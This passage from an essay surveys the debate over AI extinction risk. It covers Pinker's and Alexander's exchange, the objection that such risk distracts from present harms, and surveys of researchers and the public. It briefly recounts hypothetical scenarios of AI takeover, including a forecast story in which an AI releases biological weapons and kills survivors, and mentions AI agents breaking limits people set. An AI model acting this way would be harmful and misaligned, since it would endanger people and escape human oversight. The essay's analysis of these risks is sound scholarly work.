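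His letter listed four arguments against those scenarios. The first is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can keep rising, from animals to people to machines, until it amounts to omniscience. Pinker thinks every intelligent system works in some particular way, which suits it to certain problems and leaves it poor at the rest. It is also limited by what it knows about the world, and it can learn more only by observing and experimenting. This is an objection to the fast takeoff as well as to the idea of superintelligence, because experiments take time. An article by the writer Richard Hanania on diminishing returns to intelligence led to an email exchange in which he and Pinker discussed what such limits mean for alignment. Hanania introduces the exchange in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*.

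In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October that he needed only a common-sense notion of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a future GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and at some point the models will pass people. He expected progress to slow eventually but saw no good argument that it would do so just before AI reached the human level.

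Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record on AI. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the question correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years later.

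Alexander argued that intelligence is more than a vague term. He cited research on what psychologists call *g*, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. He argued that AI models also follow this pattern, because the ones that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

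This is a good answer to Pinker's claim that each system is good at some problems and not others, at least as a guide to what the next model will do. But newer models are larger and learn from more data of every kind, so their abilities could rise together without a single thing called intelligence causing the rise. The answer is weaker against his point about experiments. Mathematics is the field where experiments matter least, because a machine can check a proof without observing anything outside the computer. A superintelligence trying to design a new virus or predict how a government would react to a threat would probably have to test its ideas in the world, which might take months and leave traces. Neither the trophies nor Navier–Stokes shows how much this testing would slow it down.

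Pinker's long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with the end of the darker version of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. He then reported that Alexander had put the chance of AI killing everyone at between one in five and one in three, and reminded readers that 2027, the most likely year in the *AI 2027* forecast, was about six weeks away. That forecast was for when AI would overtake people. In the story, people die three years later, so an uneventful January 2027 would not count against it.

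Alexander and Pinker agree about more than their tone suggests. Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satirical verdict in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Robbins gives Pinker a point for calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". Pinker had made a broader complaint about method in 2023, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He accused people who fear extinction of building a long chain of abstract reasoning on a couple of assumptions, with one doubtful assumption after another.

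Pinker is right that nobody can measure the chance of extinction to the nearest few per cent, and a long chain of doubtful assumptions should make anyone less confident in the conclusion. But the risk can be serious even if an estimate of it is far too high. If Alexander's lower figure of 20 per cent is eight times too high, the true figure is 2.5 per cent, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. To show that serious work can wait, Pinker needs to show that the limits of intelligence make the risk much lower than that, or that they would leave people enough time to respond.

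## The objection that the concern distracts from present harms

Some critics are concerned mainly with what people neglect while they worry about dangerous AI, rather than with when it might arrive. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", a remark that Baum (2016) quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The objection predates ChatGPT but became common in the spring of 2023, after the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Hinton within weeks. They wrote that experts had been warning about the present risks of AI for many years, and that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science".

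### Nature's editorial, premise by premise

In June 2023, the Nature editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The editorial also argued that this image drives countries to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists decide which risks people discuss.

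Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning behind this and similar articles:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. Hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
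3. So it distracts people from dealing with those harms.

Both premises are empirical. The first contains four causal claims, so critics have to show that each effect occurs and that talk of extinction causes it. The second assumes that attention or money spent on one problem is lost to the other. Neither depends on whether AI could end humanity, so the conclusion could be true even if Bostrom were right about that risk. The conclusion supports Nature's advice to stop talking about doomsday only with a further moral premise, that present harms deserve the attention more. If the risk of extinction is serious, time spent on it is not obviously wasted.

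Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could easily explain both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates for decades by playing down risks, so executives do not need stories about extinction to gain influence. Politicians also continued to deal with present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

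This evidence is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT may explain most of the investment, but the warnings could still have contributed, and Newsom is only one politician. A year after his veto, he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots, so California addressed both kinds of concern. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend months removing prejudice from the training data, which someone worried about a takeover might consider useless.

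### Blaming people instead of machines

Many of the same critics say that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or too ready to believe the hype. This is the argument from human frailty, which Swoboda and colleagues set out in premises:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through some human failing.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by correcting the relevant failings.
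3. People have other good reasons to correct those failings anyway.
4. If correcting them is worthwhile anyway and also reduces the threat, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. So there is little need to spend much on them.

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some perhaps deadlier than any known. Someone would still have to decide to make one, and a government can control who buys the ingredients without a theory of superintelligence.

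The first premise is harder to defend as a claim about every case. Swoboda and colleagues imagine separate groups of researchers who each act sensibly but produce results that are dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender could call the failure to coordinate a human failing, but in that broad sense every accident with any technology is due to human failing, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to correct.

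Some failings may be impossible to correct in time, which is a further problem for the fourth premise, besides the need to study a takeover to know which failings matter. Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and nobody has found a way to settle which.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, make a more radical criticism. While writing a paper on why companies want to build AGI, they coined the acronym TESCREAL because they kept having to list the movements each influential person belonged to. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement), singularitarianism, cosmism (whose followers hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.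 In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres uses Bostrom as an example, linking him to nearly all of these movements.

Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children, and some later developed transhumanism, which aimed to surpass humanity rather than only improve it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that racist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

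Gebru and Torres also think that the loudest argument about AI takes place inside a single movement. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and the "accelerationists" who want faster progress imagine much the same future of digital minds, immortality and space settlement. According to Torres, they differ mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru says she could ignore people who thought like this a decade earlier, but they have since gained so much influence over funding and large companies that she feels they are "actually preventing me from doing my job".

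In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The label is loose, since Gebru herself said that people in the later movements on the list need not be transhumanists, and Torres said that effective altruists need not be utilitarians. The eugenic origins of an idea are a good reason to examine the values of people who hold it, but they do not show that an AI system would be easy to control. Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's worries about AI also did not depend on a vision of settling the galaxy.

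Their point about the shared goal is more damaging. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said from the start that they wanted to make advanced AI safe, and both companies then helped speed up its development. If fear of AGI helped create the companies that are building it, that fear has contributed to whatever harm their products do now. This would be worse than a distraction, and counting newspaper articles that mention extinction would not reveal it.

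### Whether the warnings sell AI

In 2026 critics again charged that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction because it advertises their products. In May the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September prompted several articles within days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment.

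The British science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. In October, he described the threat of extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused such a panic when the claims were years old, and he criticised journalists for assuming that the people who make a technology know best. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now believe it themselves. He therefore thinks critics should challenge this picture of AI and its makers instead of arguing about probabilities.

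The word "imposed" does not fit the history very well. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, and I. J. Good had made the argument half a century before them. The industry adopted a story that outsiders had told first, though it may have done a lot to spread that story, since companies have press offices and access to ministers.

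A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. For example, suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's next system is dangerous, and the company then warns the public about it. If warnings attract so much investment that the company would be 90 per cent likely to issue one whether or not the system was dangerous, your estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If it would be 90 per cent likely to warn about a dangerous system but only 60 per cent likely to warn about a safe one, your estimate should rise to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 per cent. The warning should lower your estimate only if the company is more likely to issue it when the system is safe, which could happen if executives kept quiet about real dangers for fear of regulation.

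A company's commercial motive is a reason to give its warnings less weight and to look for warnings from people with other motives. Hinton, for example, gave up a senior job at Google to speak freely. Swoboda and colleagues also point to OpenAI whistleblowers, who complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that the company's agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that wanted to use fear as advertising would have little reason to prevent such reports.

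Not all critics of the industry draw Ball's conclusion. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told the left-wing readers of The Nation to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the future, whether or not extinction is likely. This criticism does not depend on whether the executives are sincere, and if they are, they are building something they think might kill everyone.

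### The cost of ignoring a real danger

A month after the editorial, Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied to Nature in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price was a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Connelly, a historian, was its director. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, but their main complaint was that Nature had ignored the consequences of being wrong.

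They borrowed two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency department tests many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person having a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. A criminal court acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, the amount of evidence people should demand depends on which mistake is worse. Price later summed up the rule for disasters as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously.

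The Challenger disaster shows what can happen when managers ignore this rule. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven people on board died the next day. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one launch in 100.

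Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a better standard for AI. This standard is not absurdly strict, because a one in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people still means 800 expected deaths. But it is unclear what would count as a flight. It could be every new model, every year of development or the single arrival of superintelligence, and the total risk would be very different in each case.

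Price also considers whether such a low bar would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He accepts this worry, which is Pascal's mugging again, as reasonable in general, but answers that it does not apply here because the probabilities that leading AI researchers give are far from tiny. Nature could reply that other leading researchers give tiny ones. Price thinks those researchers have the heavier burden of proof, since the consequences would be much worse if they were the ones who were wrong.

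The rule is a good answer to anyone who tells people to stop talking about extinction, but it is less useful for deciding how much they should talk about it, because false alarms also do harm. If the distraction objection is right, they harm people whom software wrongly refuses a loan or reports to the police. Price and Connelly give this harm little weight because they do not think that attention to one kind of risk must reduce attention to the other.

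### Rules that would help with both

Another reply is that some of the same rules would reduce both kinds of harm. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Price thinks responsible regulation has to cover both, and Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about laws on present harms.

Giving outside inspectors access to AI companies could help with both present harms and long-term risks. An inspector who can read a company's internal test results can check whether its model treats job applicants unfairly and whether its agents break the limits people set for them. Legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents would also help with both. A regulator that already has investigators and legal powers could respond more quickly to a new danger than one set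 up after the danger appeared.

The two groups disagree about other measures. Someone who fears that terrorists or a rogue system could misuse a powerful model may want a few closely guarded companies to control it, while those who fear corporate power will want the opposite, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Independent researchers can study bias more easily when a company publishes its model, but the company cannot take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous. Even when the groups agree on a rule, an inspector with a month at a company has to choose which tests to do first.

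### Testing the objection on newspaper readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested one part of the objection directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

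Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential threats changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | First measured | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
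| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The only sign of distraction, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the June experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The rise of 0.18 suggests the opposite, since people who had read about extinction became slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms. In every group, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

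The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants answered after reading five headlines once, not after years of coverage. They could also rate themselves as more worried about everything, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the findings do not settle the effects on funding, regulation and the choice of experts. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

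According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The same article accuses rich countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

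Events in 2025 offer a rough test of whether fear of extinction was crowding present harms out of policy. If it was, governments should have done more about those harms once the fear receded. But Trump cancelled a Biden order that had also covered bias and fraud, and the British government announced that its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. Economic growth and national security took priority over both sets of concerns. This evidence comes from only two governments, and the Paris summit did give more time to jobs and the public interest, but extinction was clearly not the only issue competing with present harms for officials' attention.

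### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far the two research communities have separated. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 (9.5 per cent) matched both.

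They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. In this network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined people in the same category. A path of five links or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two, but the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, and it has little to do with safety and ethics. About half of the authors in the network had also published work that matched both sets of terms, which is hard to reconcile with two closed camps.

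"Safety" in this study includes work on making models resist tampering or handle unfamiliar data, much of which is unrelated to extinction. The gap between people who fear a takeover and people who study bias could therefore be wider or narrower than the figures suggest. Co-authorship also shows little about whether researchers read each other's work, and it can't show whether one group diverts funding from the other. The nearly equal numbers of papers are weak evidence that safety has not crowded out ethics, because two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and the study leaves out the online forums where a lot of safety research appears.

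### Attempts to join the two groups

Proposals to reconcile the two sides came before most of the dispute. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was the wrong one to have. He suggested that both should unite in support of AI that benefits society, against people who develop it mainly out of intellectual interest. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that it is a mistake to treat near-term and long-term problems as disconnected, partly because decisions people make about technology now can limit their choices later.

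Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, traced part of the trouble to the words themselves. They found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" for four different distinctions:

- capabilities: whether the work concerns today's AI or much more advanced systems;
- impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects or effects far in the future;
- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or are largely speculating;
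- extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to the largest.

These distinctions often sort the same issue differently. Biased software already in use could entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Researchers may neglect such problems if they think they have to choose between today's chatbots and superintelligence. Treating the distinctions as one also helps to explain why Oren Etzioni's survey didn't address Bostrom's point. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it is to work on the risks of superintelligence now.

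Better definitions cannot remove that disagreement, or disagreements about values. *Bridging the gap* proposes working around them with the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, a researcher who fears an AI takeover and a lawyer who has seen the police arrest the wrong person because of facial recognition could both support compulsory testing by outsiders without agreeing on which danger is worse.

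Researchers have only partly adopted these proposals. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI covers both subjects in its name and its conference, but Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and tests that check a model for fairness and resistance to misuse at the same time. Governments have gone further towards the kind of agreement that *Bridging the gap* describes, perhaps unintentionally. Andy Burnham's proposed compact includes incident reporting and independent checks, which would suit both groups, but no country is yet obliged to follow it.

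## What AI researchers and the public believe

Since 2012, researchers and pollsters have asked people directly whether they think the danger from AI is real, which can't be inferred from the number of papers, job advertisements and summits on the subject. Belief in the danger seems to have grown much less than attention to it, although small changes in wording change the answers considerably, and most surveys cover only people who are willing to reply.

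### AI researchers from 2012 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) provides a baseline from shortly before *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts to find out how many shared a concern that other people ignored or considered science fiction. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (an existential catastrophe). The 170 people who replied gave the worst outcome 18 per cent on average, so the concern was not rare among them even then.

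The overall average combines groups with very different estimates. The 72 respondents from conferences on AGI put the probability of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent, while the 29 from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers put it at 8 per cent. People who attend a conference on AGI already take the idea seriously, and they made up more than 40 per cent of the sample.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey covered only when superintelligence might arrive, but AI Impacts also asked how advanced AI might turn out. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and hundreds of scientists signed the statement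 on extinction between 2016 and 2023. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent even when opinion shifts.

In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts heard from 2,778 researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, ten researchers who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent would have a median of 5 and a mean of 16.3, though only two of them answered 5.

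*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses the 2023 figures as a benchmark for the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The models learned from text that people wrote, so their answers are not independent evidence about the danger. The human answers came before the hacking incidents and mathematical results of 2026, and researchers may have changed their minds since.

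### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of its question. When it limited the period to the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4 per cent, a figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes. When it asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people being unable to control AI, the median doubled to 10 per cent. It would be inconsistent for one person to give both medians, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

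Between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The lower figure comes from the question about an "extremely bad" outcome, in which respondents had to assume that AI would one day outperform people at every task. That assumption should have raised their estimates, but having to divide 100 per cent among several outcomes, most of them less bad, probably lowered them.

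Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually surpass people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he said almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed out that effective altruist organisations had helped fund AI Impacts' work.

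Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that they should be asked in at least one survey. She did not think this had to exclude other subjects. She also pointed out that she had written about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

Dietterich's objection is sound when a question contains an assumption. A researcher might think superhuman AI has a 30 per cent chance of ever existing and, if it exists, a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. That researcher puts the risk of extinction from superhuman AI at 3 per cent, so a newspaper that reports only the 10 per cent misleads its readers. But the question that produced the mean of 16.2 per cent does not assume superhuman AI, so anyone who thinks it is impossible could answer zero. Adding a mechanism to the question, as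 van Erven wanted, might well have raised the estimates, since mentioning loss of control raised them.

A bigger problem is that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and only about 14 per cent replied. Half of those who answered the general question put the risk at 5 per cent or more. If only a fifth of the researchers who did not reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 24 per cent, and the median would be below 5 per cent. But they might have been just as worried and too busy to reply. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics specialist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

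### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to avoid suggesting any particular danger, and analysed 3,718 answers. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Karanam concluded that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

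This result is compatible with a median estimate of 5 per cent. Suppose that 97 out of 100 researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will end humanity and a 90 per cent chance that criminals will use it to do serious harm, and that they name criminals as their greatest worry. The other three think the chance of extinction is 60 per cent and name that instead. Then 3 per cent of the group worry most about extinction, and the median estimate for extinction is 5 per cent.

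The example assumes that people worry more about what is likely than about what would be worst. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake news. Researchers who meant the 5 per cent literally and ranked their worries by expected deaths would have put extinction first. So either most researchers do not rank their worries that way, or many used "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely" without thinking much about the number.

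The London survey also doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about the risks they didn't name. Only 4.5 per cent named bias and 1.3 per cent environmental damage, and few people would conclude that AI researchers don't care about either. Alignment and control (4.0 per cent), the loss of human agency (1.0 per cent) and existential risk together come to 8.4 per cent, more than for jobs, if nobody named more than one of the three. Karanam did most of the sorting by hand, so the exact shares depend on one person's judgement about where such categories begin and end. The survey came from a centre for responsible innovation, so it may have attracted researchers particularly interested in AI's effects on society.

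### Safety specialists and a Harvard audience

Individual experts disagree widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from less than 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Such lists include only people who volunteered a number, and people with extreme views may be keener to do so.

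In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether experts' knowledge of safety research could explain their disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Of the 111 experts surveyed, mostly academics, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, so thinking that researchers should be concerned does not imply a high estimate of the danger.

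Only 21 per cent of Field's participants knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. When Field gave participants short passages, including one by Stuart Russell, their views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

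About 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. They were more familiar with the terms and more worried, so they may account for part of the correlation.

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with a range of 5 to 95 per cent. The question did not mention AI, and at least one person was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but thought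 there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

Most of the people the organisers invited had already decided that these risks deserve their time, and someone who thought the danger negligible would probably have chosen a different career. When asked where more resources should go, 43 of the 59 respondents chose the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On balance, even this group slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to takeover by misaligned AI.

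Kestin and Soares studied how people's views change when they hear the argument for AI risk. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

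Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was already about 50 per cent, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Its members had chosen to attend an evening about a book that predicts everyone's death, and their estimates were conditional on companies developing AI largely unimpeded. Only about half of those present completed both questionnaires, and some may have given higher answers out of politeness. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and it did not follow respondents beyond that evening.

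The Harvard results also cast some doubt on Field's explanation. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave about the same estimates as newcomers, and afterwards they gave lower ones. But probably few people who knew the argument and thought it silly came to the talk.

### The American public

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". The figures below come from YouGov's first polls on the question, YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025), YouGov (2026) and, for late 2024, MarketingProfs.

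| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 (two polls) | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

Americans were therefore no more concerned in the spring of 2026 than in the month after the pause letter. The dip in between is probably real, since the polls' margins of error are only about 3 or 4 percentage points. It roughly coincided with the fall in official interest between the Bletchley and Paris summits.

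In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov removed earlier questions that might have frightened people and got almost the same result. But "concerned" is a weak word, and 25 per cent of respondents in that poll were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI came fifth among nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66 per cent), a pandemic and climate change. Only 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about extinction caused by AI. YouGov attributes this to a habit of mind that may also have affected the AI researchers, who gave higher estimates when a question named a cause.

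Fewer people hold the stronger view that extinction is likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else, which is practically the same given the rounding.

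Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. Many of the 27 per cent who said extinction was likely may also not have believed it firmly, since saying so to a pollster has no consequences. People are more willing to call the risk a priority when someone suggests it. In July 2023, 70 per cent of voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, according to Kestin and Soares, although only about 40 per cent of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey did.

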